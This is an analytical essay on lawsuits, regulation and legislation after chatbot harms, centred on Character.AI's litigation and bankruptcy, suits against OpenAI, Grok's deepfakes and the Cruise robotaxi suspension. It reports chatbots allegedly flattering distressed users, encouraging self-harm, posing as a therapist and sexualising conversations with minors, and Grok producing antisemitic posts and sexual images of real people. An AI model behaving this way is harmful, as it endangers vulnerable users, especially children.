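# AI harms blamed on a single developer, and whether the response reached the whole industry

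## The products, the companies and the kinds of response

Since October 2024, families, state governments and regulators have repeatedly accused particular companies over harms connected with chatbots. Parents have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the suicides of their teenage children. Regulators in Britain and the European Union have investigated the social network X over sexualised images that its users made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The responses to such accusations differ in which companies they bind. A payment to one family does not bind a rival with a similar product, but a statute can apply to companies that nobody has accused.

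### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that its developer has adjusted, or "trained", on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the conversation so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 200 words takes a few hundred such rounds. Nobody writes the replies in advance, and the same question can produce different answers.

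A model trained only to predict text is not a pleasant conversationalist, so developers train it further on examples of good replies and on people's ratings of its output. This second round of training gives a chatbot its manner. Because people tend to rate agreement highly, it can also lead the model to flatter users, a fault researchers call sycophancy.

The operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's first message that influences every reply. It may set the chatbot's name and tone, rule out certain subjects, or specify how to respond when a user mentions suicide. Users seldom see it. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, while retraining a model takes far more time and money, so operators often change the prompt first after a scandal. xAI changed Grok's instructions in July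 2025, after the chatbot had posted antisemitic messages on X. Such instructions don't guarantee the chatbot's behavior, because the model takes them into account along with all the other text in the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI are developers and also operators, because they build models and offer chatbots to the public. Many smaller companies rent a model from a developer and write only the system prompt. So when one operator fixes a problem in its own prompt, the fix does not reach any other operator's chatbot, even if both run on the same model.

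### Companions and assistants

A companion chatbot is one built or used to maintain a human-like relationship over many conversations. It typically has a name and a personality, remembers earlier conversations and asks how the user is feeling. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a chatbot offered for many tasks, from homework to computer code, and not sold mainly as a companion.

The underlying technology is the same, and the user decides what to talk about. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that many young people treated Character.AI's characters as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Plaintiffs have also described ChatGPT in a similar role. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a lawsuit in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. An assistant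 that remembers earlier conversations and replies warmly can become a confidant even if no one advertised it as one.

Readers of the first AI companion laws disagree about which products they cover. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025), took the two states' statutes to be aimed at systems that simulate companionship rather than task-based chatbots. CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, reported that California's law would bind companies offering chatbots such as ChatGPT. Coverage depends largely on how a law defines these products. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) distinguishes definitions based on what a system can do, how it behaves in conversation, and what its maker designed or marketed it for. A definition based on capability may include general-purpose assistants and tutoring tools, while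 one based on marketing could leave out an assistant that thousands of people use as a friend.

### Three companies

Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, lets users create their own chatbot characters (Dent, *Character.AI just filed for bankruptcy*, 2026). According to Harrison Dupré, state attorneys general say that the company's data include the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. In October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, under which a business keeps running while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. It cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

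OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known general-purpose assistant, in November 2022. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued the company in August 2025 over their son's suicide. More families and nine states have also sued since then.

xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, makes Grok and offers it inside X as well as separately. The connection has legal weight, because the EU's Digital Services Act obliges very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and that X should have covered it in its risk reports. None of X's three annual reports did.

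The main events up to 5 December 2026 were these:

- 22 October 2024: Megan Garcia sues Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III.
- 21 May 2025: a federal judge in Florida lets most of Garcia's claims go forward.
- 8 July 2025: Grok posts antisemitic messages on X.
- 26 August 2025: Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI.
- 11 September 2025: the US Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into seven companies' chatbots.
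- 13 October 2025: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signs SB 243, the state's first companion-chatbot law.
- 5 November 2025: New York's companion law, the first in the country, takes effect.
- 25 November 2025: Character.AI closes open-ended chat to users under 18.
- Late 2025 and early 2026: X users make sexualised images of real people, children among them, with Grok.
- 1 January 2026: the core duties of SB 243 take effect.
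- January 2026: Character.AI and Google agree to settle with Garcia and other families.
- January 2026: Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opens an investigation of X over Grok.
- Spring 2026: Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington have enacted companion-chatbot laws, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).
- June 2026: Florida sues OpenAI.
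- 10 September 2026: Newsom signs a second chatbot law, named after Adam Raine and supported by OpenAI, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.
- 12 October 2026: Character.AI announces its bankruptcy filing.
- 14 October 2026: eight more states sue OpenAI.
- 28 October 2026: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs a ban on "unsafe" companion features for minors, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.
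- November 2026: 42 attorneys general ask the bankruptcy court to block the sale of Character.AI's user data.
- 2 December 2026: Character.AI names the winning bidder for its platform in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), with a court hearing on the sale to follow on 7 and 8 December.
- 2 December 2026: an EU ban on AI "nudification" starts to apply.

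### Kinds of response, from the narrowest reach to the widest

The least a company can do is change its own product, for example by rewriting a system prompt, adding an age check or withdrawing a feature. xAI pledged to improve Grok after the scandal over sexualised images. Months later, in June 2026, an investigation found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). A voluntary change does not bind other companies, and the company that makes it can normally undo it at any time. It may still have legal consequences, because a company that advertises safety it does not deliver could be sued for deceiving its customers.

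Many lawsuits end in a settlement, a contract in which the defendant gives something, usually money, and the plaintiff drops the case. No judge or jury decides whether the defendant did wrong, and the defendant often admits no wrongdoing. The January 2026 settlements bind only Character.AI, Google and the families who agreed to them. Other operators of companion chatbots owe nothing under these settlements and, where the terms are confidential, cannot find out what the families obtained.

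A penalty or court order is compulsory, but it too applies to a named party. In July 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Labour MP Jess Asato was seeking an order to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. Such an order would not bind the makers of other image generators. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), but only X would pay. Vergnolle, however, expects the outcome of the European Commission's investigation of X, still undecided on 3 December 2026, to influence practice across the industry, because the Commission could make clear that platforms must include built-in services in their risk reports.

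In the United States, the party seeking a penalty or an order is often a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who is elected in most states and can sue in the public interest without representing a particular victim. Attorneys general usually bring consumer-protection suits, which allege unfair or deceptive business practices. The eight who sued OpenAI in October 2026 coordinated their work and share lawyers, but each filed separately in their own state's court, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. With Florida's earlier suit, nine state courts are now considering many of the same claims and could rule differently. Even if all nine states won, the judgments would bind only OpenAI.

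A court ruling can affect companies outside the case, even long before a trial. Early in a lawsuit the defendant often files a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the law would give the plaintiff no remedy even if every alleged fact were true. A judge who denies the motion has not decided whether those facts are true. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway denied most of the motion in Garcia's case and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US constitution. The ruling bound Garcia and the companies she had sued. Later plaintiffs can cite it against OpenAI or any other company, but other judges are free to disagree because it came from a trial court. An appeals court's decision would have bound the trial courts beneath it, but the parties settled before there was one.

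Rivals sometimes copy the blamed company's changes. In January 2026, two months after Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its own AI characters. Meta was already under pressure over its own chatbots, so it is hard to say how much of this was imitation. Imitation can spread a safeguard through an industry quickly, but it does not oblige any company to adopt one, so a competitor that prefers to keep its teenage users can do so.

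In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, began an inquiry into the risks that chatbots pose to children, as The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* mentions. The agency sent orders to seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The orders require these companies to answer questions but not to change their products, and they do not apply to any other company.

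Only a general rule, a legal duty on every company that offers a given kind of product, binds companies whether or not anyone has complained about them. Morrison Foerster point out that California's SB 243 and New York's 2025 law apply to any operator that offers companion chatbots to people in the state, wherever the operator has its offices. New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, while California added a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under the law themselves. The EU's new ban on AI-generated sexual content made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material also applies whichever company's system is involved, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

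Even a general rule has limited coverage, because its definitions and exceptions determine which products and companies it binds. It may also require very little. James Steyer, who heads the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", The Answer Detroit reported. A year later, in a remark quoted by Levy, Steyer praised New York's ban on unsafe companion features as "the strongest kids’ AI safety bill in the country". The widest response is not always the strictest. SB 243 requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to issue a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, while Character.AI, acting alone, stopped offering minors open-ended chat.

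## The argument that blaming one company prevents general reform

According to one argument, blaming a single company for a harm makes a general rule less likely, because people regard the problem as solved once that company has paid. The argument has four premises:

1. The public account of a harm assigns it to one developer.
2. The harm comes from design choices that the developer's rivals share.
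3. The remedies bind only that developer.
4. Once it has paid a penalty or left the market, pressure for general rules fades.

The conclusion is that the same harm remains possible elsewhere.

If rivals' products share the design and the remedy covers only one company, rivals' users are still at risk the day after a settlement. The argument that this risk lasts depends on the claim that punishing the company causes pressure for reform to fade. Public attention moves on from most subjects eventually, and if legislators would have lost interest just as quickly with nobody punished, then blame did not prevent reform. The claim about the public account is meant to explain how punishment could have this effect. People who believe that a bad company caused a death may consider the matter closed when the company pays, while people who blame a type of product will not.

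The conclusion also fails if the cause was specific to one company. In October 2021, a test car from the self-driving company Pony.AI hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles withdrew the company's permit. Federal investigators found that tiny rounding errors in Pony.AI's software could shut down the driving system, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The company corrected the code and the recall covered only three vehicles, so a rule for the whole industry would have added little.

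### Focusing events and policy windows

The opposing argument is that blaming one company helps general reform. Legislators seldom act on a general warning that a technology might hurt children. A mother who can name her son and the company she holds responsible gives them a witness and a specific case to check a draft bill against. Legislatures usually write laws for a type of product, so a bill prompted by anger at one company will normally apply to its rivals too.

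Political scientists have studied how disasters lead to laws for decades. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland calls these focusing events, meaning sudden calamities that make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. Only some of them changed political agendas and eventually policy.

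The partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 led to reform beyond that site. The accident released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, according to The Option Space, a newsletter that has examined past disasters for lessons about AI. Yet a presidential commission's report prompted major reforms at the federal nuclear regulator, including changes to operator training and emergency planning. The industry also founded an institute that inspected plants and compared the performance of all its members.

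The chatbot cases fit Birkland's description less closely. The public learns of an earthquake at once, but the deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine became widely known months later, when their parents sued. Because a lawsuit names a defendant, the public learned of each death and the company blamed for it at the same time.

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* offers an explanation of why attention alone does not produce a law. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe the theory's three "streams": the problems competing for policymakers' attention, the solutions that people inside and outside government are developing, and the political conditions of the moment. A policy window is a short opportunity to join the three. The people who join them are called policy entrepreneurs, and they invest time, energy and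 money in getting a change adopted.

Most policy windows close before anyone uses them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016). Attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist beforehand. A child-safety group that already has a draft bill when a scandal breaks is therefore in a much better position than one that still has to write it.

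Kingdon's theory is compatible with both arguments about blame. Public anger at a company can open a policy window, and a settlement that takes the story out of the news might close it. A lawsuit that stays in the headlines for two years may therefore do more to bring about a general rule than one the company settles within weeks, even if the family receives the same amount.

Whether blaming one company prevents general reform also depends on how people tell the story. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a study of the theories that Birkland and Kingdon began, notes that policy entrepreneurs use narratives to establish what an event means and to argue for changes that would prevent another. Campaigners can present a death as the work of a reckless start-up, which fits the argument that blame prevents wider reform, or they can present the same death as the result of a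 product that no company should offer to children, which does not.

### What AI incidents add

*The Option Space* applies Kingdon's framework to AI and treats the release of ChatGPT as an event that opened a policy window. Governments set up AI safety institutes and EU legislators amended the draft AI Act, though no binding international agreement followed. One company's product drew a response aimed at the whole industry, without a death or a scandal. At a Dublin conference covered in IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026), Simon MacDougall of the data company ZoomInfo similarly said that the biggest event is not always the one that drives new regulation.

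Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found signs that an identifiable culprit does not make a response more likely, and may make one less likely. They analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, and looked closely at the 48 for which the editors had recorded a response. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. The developer and deployer were both unknown in 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with responses. Four-fifths of the incidents without a known culprit involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people.

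In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reported that AI-generated nude images of female classmates were circulating. The police recovered no images, and nobody identified the maker of the software. A 14-year-old student and her mother still campaigned in Washington, New Jersey committed to drafting new criminal laws, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against sharing such images. The opposing argument combines a named company with a named victim. Westfield had victims who could testify but no company to blame, which suggests that the victim may matter more.

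The percentages are weak evidence. They correspond to about 16 incidents with a single responsible organisation and 14 with none, from a database that is not representative of AI harms. The recorded "responses" also range from company statements to a letter from one parent to other parents. Deepfakes frightened people as a new threat, so the demand for laws may have had little to do with the lack of a responsible organisation.

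### Causal, legal and narrative attribution

Writers on AI incidents use the word "attribution" in different ways. *The Option Space* lists five conditions under which disasters have led to international agreements, and uses "attribution" for unambiguous evidence of what caused the event. In *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay on whether a disaster would lead governments to restrain AI development, attribution requires only that people perceive AI as the cause, whether or not it was.

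Causal attribution identifies what produced a harm, legal attribution determines who is liable for it, and narrative attribution concerns whom the public blames. The four-premise argument uses all three. Its claim about the public account is narrative, its claim about shared design is causal, and its claim about remedies is mainly legal. In some awkward cases, the three kinds of attribution point to different companies.

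A character that one Character.AI user writes may later give another user harmful replies. The character author's description and the company's model and safeguards all contribute to the result. Plaintiffs will usually sue the company, since the author may be anonymous and have no money. The company can reply that a user supplied the character, and American law generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. But a reply generated by the company's own model is not obviously a user's post. The public is likely to blame the company either way. Running the same description on a rival's model would help to show how much of the harm came from the character and how much from Character.AI's choices.

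Suing an investor raises a different difficulty. Garcia sued Google, which had business ties to Character.AI but did not operate its chatbot. Shareholders are not ordinarily liable for a company's wrongs, even if their money made the product possible, so a plaintiff has to show that the investor did something more, such as supply a component or knowingly help. News coverage may barely mention such a defendant, but its liability could matter a great deal for reform, because a financier or supplier that deals with several chatbot companies would then have a reason to demand safeguards from all of them.

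When an app runs on another company's model, the fault may lie in the app's system prompt, and correcting the prompt may be enough. If the fault lies in the model, every other app built on that model may have it too. Richards and colleagues found no response from large technology companies in the incidents where other businesses had used their language models, though Microsoft and Google had responded to incidents involving their own chatbots. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* describes a similar danger with armed police robots, where people might blame the manufacturer or the police department and overlook the companies developing the AI. In such cases the public blames an operator, so the argument's first premise is false as worded. The conclusion can still be true, because the operator bears the consequences while its rivals keep using the model.

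Public blame can even affect who a general rule applies to. Richards and colleagues observe that efforts to legislate on deepfakes focused almost entirely on the people who made or shared them. Social networks, which let users post such images under names that nobody can verify, received little attention.

### Evidence for and against each premise

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
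|---|---|---|
| The public account blames one developer | News reports and hearings name one company and treat its conduct as exceptional | They discuss rivals or the whole type of product |
| Rivals share the cause | The same test produces the same harmful behaviour in several companies' products | The fault turns out to lie in one company's code, instructions or conduct |
| Remedies bind only that developer | Rivals may lawfully keep the feature that led to the penalty | A law or a binding court decision obliges rivals to change it too |
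| Punishment makes pressure fade | Bills and hearings stop soon after a settlement or closure, and legislators give it as the reason | Work on general rules continues after the company has paid or gone |

The last premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what a legislature would have done if the company had gone unpunished. A bill may also fail for other reasons, such as lobbying, cost or an election. California adopted SB 243 three months before Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia, so that law is not evidence that pressure for reform continues after a settlement. The state's second chatbot law, signed eight months after the settlement, is a better test, although by then the lawsuits against OpenAI were keeping the subject in the news.

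### The Cruise robotaxi

An earlier AI case has run long enough to test all four premises. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), operated driverless taxis (robotaxis) in San Francisco. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which shares authority over robotaxis with the DMV, allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, stalled at junctions and collided with a fire engine. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

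On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) alleged that the video Cruise showed officials the next day ended at the first stop, and that Cruise did not tell them about the second movement. The department learned of it from another agency and received the additional footage on 13 October.

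On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, but let it continue testing with a safety driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. The statement and the suspension order together show that two concern how the cars behaved and two concern what Cruise had failed to disclose. Cruise never regained its driverless permits. GM announced in late 2024 that it would stop funding the business, and in February 2025 the company confirmed that the passenger service would not return.

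Officials blamed Cruise, even though a human driver had caused the first impact and fled. The missing footage shifted attention from the accident to the company's honesty. But the city's public complaints extended beyond Cruise. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority had asked the state to reject the expansion of Waymo, a rival robotaxi company, citing driverless cars that obstructed traffic. On the day of Cruise's suspension, David Chiu, the city attorney, repeated a request that the state reverse the unlimited expansion of such cars, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

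Whether rivals shared the cause depends on the failure. If the DMV's account is right, Cruise was responsible for withholding the footage, and the Assembly paper mentions no case of a rival's car dragging someone. But stalled cars were a problem for the industry. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

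The premise about narrow remedies holds with little qualification. The suspension applied only to Cruise. Waymo kept operating, and by September 2025 it was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California.

Pressure for general rules continued, though. California passed AB 1777, a law on driverless cars and emergency services, in 2024, while Cruise still lacked its permits. The DMV formally proposed new rules for all operators in April 2025, two months after the end of Cruise's taxi service became final. It adopted them on 28 April 2026, two and a half years after the crash.

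California's new rules for autonomous vehicles require operators to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). An ordinary driverless car must complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before commercial use. Operators must also report stalled vehicles and system failures, so the DMV can notice a pattern before it becomes a scandal. Lupo's *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (2023) supports a similar approach for AI in general, in which regulators revise flexible rules as they collect data on incidents.

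It is less clear that the crash caused the reform. The Assembly paper traces AB 1777 to concerns among San Francisco's public safety officials, and the bill's provisions mostly address blocked streets and poor communication with emergency crews. The DMV's new power to limit fleet size resembles the voluntary cut Cruise accepted before the crash. This fits Kingdon's theory rather well, since officials already had a workable solution when attention peaked. It also means the dragging may only have strengthened an existing case for reform based on the stalled cars.

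The circumstances were also unusually favourable to reform. A 2012 law had given California a permit system for self-driving cars, so an agency with its own staff and legal powers could keep working on the rules after Cruise had gone. American chatbot operators need no comparable permit, so no agency has a standing duty to revise permit conditions. The Cruise case is therefore strong evidence that general reform can continue after one company is punished, but it reveals little about how often this happens without such a regulator.

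The new rules were not stricter in every respect. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. According to the Assembly paper, the notice carries no specified penalty. The same regulations lifted California's ban on driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds.

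## Remedies that bind one company: the Character.AI cases

Character.AI had no permit that an agency could suspend, as California had suspended Cruise's, so the first attempt to hold the company responsible for a child's death was a private lawsuit.

### Garcia's allegations and the defendants' answers

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, who is a lawyer, sued in a federal court in Orlando that October. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), her statement to a US Senate subcommittee, she called the case the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a suicide.

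Most of Garcia's allegations concern how the company built the app. She alleges that its designers gave the characters human mannerisms, a detailed memory and a habit of echoing and approving a user's feelings, all to keep children talking. Sewell's companion chatbot allegedly presented itself as a romantic partner, engaged in sexual role-play and posed as a licensed psychotherapist. When he wrote about suicidal thoughts, she says, it never told him to talk to a human being, and the app had no means of alerting an adult. The company had marketed the app as safe for children of 12 and over. Any rival could have made the same design choices, so a verdict for Garcia would have raised questions about other products too.

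Character.AI's main defence, which it raised in January 2025, was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the case. FIRE, a free-speech group that sides with the company on this point, says in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that the amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University reported that the developers' lawyers also warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry.

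Google replied that it and Character.AI were entirely separate. Garcia's case against Google rested on the companies' shared history. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google with dozens of colleagues in a 2024 deal. Google paid $2.7 billion as part of it, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Garcia alleged that Google had knowingly helped to develop the app and now held licensing rights to the technology. Google could also afford a large award, which became important once Character.AI ran out of money.

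Other families also sued. In December 2024 the parents of two Texas children alleged that characters had encouraged a 17-year-old boy to harm himself and had exposed a younger girl to sexual content. In September 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who had died by suicide in 2023, sued, as did a New York family whose daughter had survived a suicide attempt.

### The ruling of 21 May 2025

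Judge Anne Conway heard the parties in Garcia's case on 28 April 2025. Her *Order* in May mostly denied the defendants' motions to dismiss. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) lists product liability, wrongful death, unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense) and intentional infliction of emotional distress among the claims. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Conway dismissed only the emotional distress claim, because Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct.

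Product-liability law lets an injured person recover money from the maker of a defective product, often without proving carelessness, but it does not usually cover ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product-liability claim by two mushroom pickers who became seriously ill after relying on a guidebook. The court held that the law covered the book as an object but not the information in it. A chatbot app is hard to classify under this distinction because a company designs and distributes it like a product, but the user receives only words.

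Conway found that the app could count as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas that a character expressed. Conway wrote that the conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects" (quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*), which answers a possible objection that the characters' words had done the harm.

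This distinction between design defects and expressed ideas works well for age checks and less well for the language model. Training a model is a design choice, but the model's tendency to agree with a distressed user appears only in the wording of its replies. A trial court would have had to decide whether that tendency was a design defect or an expressed idea, but Garcia's case never reached trial.

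The free-speech defence was a separate obstacle, because the constitution severely limits a court's power to award damages for protected speech. According to the Free Speech Center's report, Conway accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the app with video games and other protected media, and Conway thought they had not shown why the comparison held. Unlike a game's dialogue, a chatbot's replies are not chosen in advance by a writer.

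FIRE called this analysis cursory. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also criticised the ruling, pointing out that chatbots communicate with people through words. That is a serious objection, since a reader can learn from a text or be moved by it regardless of what produced it. But Conway had left the question of protection open, and the company could have raised it again with more evidence.

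Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component manufacturer. A component supplier is not normally liable for the whole product, but it can be if it substantially helped integrate the component into a defective design. Google argued that Garcia had not identified any Google component in the app or any such involvement. According to Winston & Strawn, Conway pointed to allegations that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have run without Google's technical infrastructure. Google told Law360 that it strongly disagreed and had not made "any component part" of the app.

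The claims could proceed against Character.AI, both founders and Google, as Garcia's lawyers announced in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025). The founders' status as defendants was less settled, because Shazeer continued to argue that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over him. Garcia was still opposing his motion in September 2025.

The decision came from a trial court, so it gave OpenAI and Meta no new legal duty. The defendants could not count on a quick appeal because, as FIRE notes, federal courts give no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The practical effects were larger. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, predicted that the decision would lead lawyers to bring more cases, but acknowledged that such early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. Adam Raine's parents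 sued OpenAI three months after the decision, although they might well have done so anyway.

The component theory had the widest potential reach because it could apply to a supplier that serves many chatbot operators. Google settled, so no higher court reviewed the theory in this case, and its force depends on whether other judges accept it.

### Changes to the app

Character.AI began changing its product well before any court could order it to. On the day Garcia sued, it announced new protections for minors and a pop-up that would direct users to a suicide-prevention line. In December 2024 it introduced a separate model for teenagers, with tighter limits on romantic content. In 2025 it began offering parents summaries of their children's activity.

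On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and limit their chats to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters, and the company said it would introduce tools to estimate users' ages. The company mentioned recent news reports and questions from regulators in its announcement. By then it also faced several lawsuits and a federal inquiry, and California had just adopted SB 243, so outsiders cannot tell which pressure was decisive.

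Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company describing the steps as "more conservative than our peers". Character.AI could lose users by being stricter than its rivals, because teenagers who lost their favourite characters could switch to another app. They would then face whatever risks that app posed. In 2026 Character.AI added further measures, including stronger monitoring of conversations.

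A journalist's brief test in October 2026 gives slight evidence that the changes helped. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce harmful exchanges described in a state's lawsuit and could not. But chatbots answer the same message differently each time, so the app may still produce harmful replies that one person's test did not elicit.

### What the settlements left undecided

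On 7 January 2026 the parties told Conway's court that they had settled, and the court dismissed and closed the case, according to the *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Character.AI and Google also agreed to settle with the families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The companies did not publish the terms. The case came back before the court the next month because a law firm claimed, as payment for its work, a share of any money the parents had received.

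The settlement in Garcia's case left open whether the app was defective, whether it contributed to Sewell's death, and whether Google had helped to build a dangerous product. It therefore gave other families no verdict to rely on and did not establish for other companies which features a careful designer would have left out.

One unanswered question was whether a company can use trade-secret law to keep a child's conversations from the child's family. Garcia told the Senate that her lawyers had read messages her son wrote shortly before his death, but that she could not see them because Character.AI claimed they were its trade secrets. Other parents may face the same claim, and a public decision could have clarified the law for them.

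Besides providing money and ending the family's ordeal, settling also avoided the risk of an appeal that could have made later suits against chatbot companies harder. Had Garcia won at trial, Character.AI could have appealed on free speech grounds, and a decision in its favour would have bound the federal courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Because the case ended first, other plaintiffs can still cite Conway's ruling, though it remains uncertain whether the ruling was right.

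Private settlements do not prevent a state from suing over the same product. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, seeking civil penalties, surrender of the company's profits and a permanent court order against the alleged conduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The public complaint was redacted at first, but in October the attorney general shared the hidden passages with Reuters. In them, the state alleges that characters encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves.

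Oberoi reports that the conversations took place in 2025, after Garcia had sued and Character.AI had announced its first safety changes. If the allegations are true, those changes did not reliably prevent the behaviour that had led to the first lawsuit. But the complaint does not give the ages of the users in its examples, and their full circumstances are unclear. It also cannot show how well the later ban on open-ended chat for minors has worked.

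Kentucky's suit concerns one company, but the attorneys general had not treated the problem as Character.AI's alone. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to leading AI companies about sexualised conversations with minors and other harms, and that December 42 attorneys general demanded safeguards from Character.AI and other developers. Neither letter could oblige the companies to change anything.

### Bankruptcy and auction

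Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, four days after Reuters published the Kentucky allegations, but its troubles began earlier. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, and its founders left in 2024. The company listed lawsuits and regulation among its reasons for filing, but how much they contributed is unknown, so it would be wrong to treat the bankruptcy simply as a punishment for the deaths.

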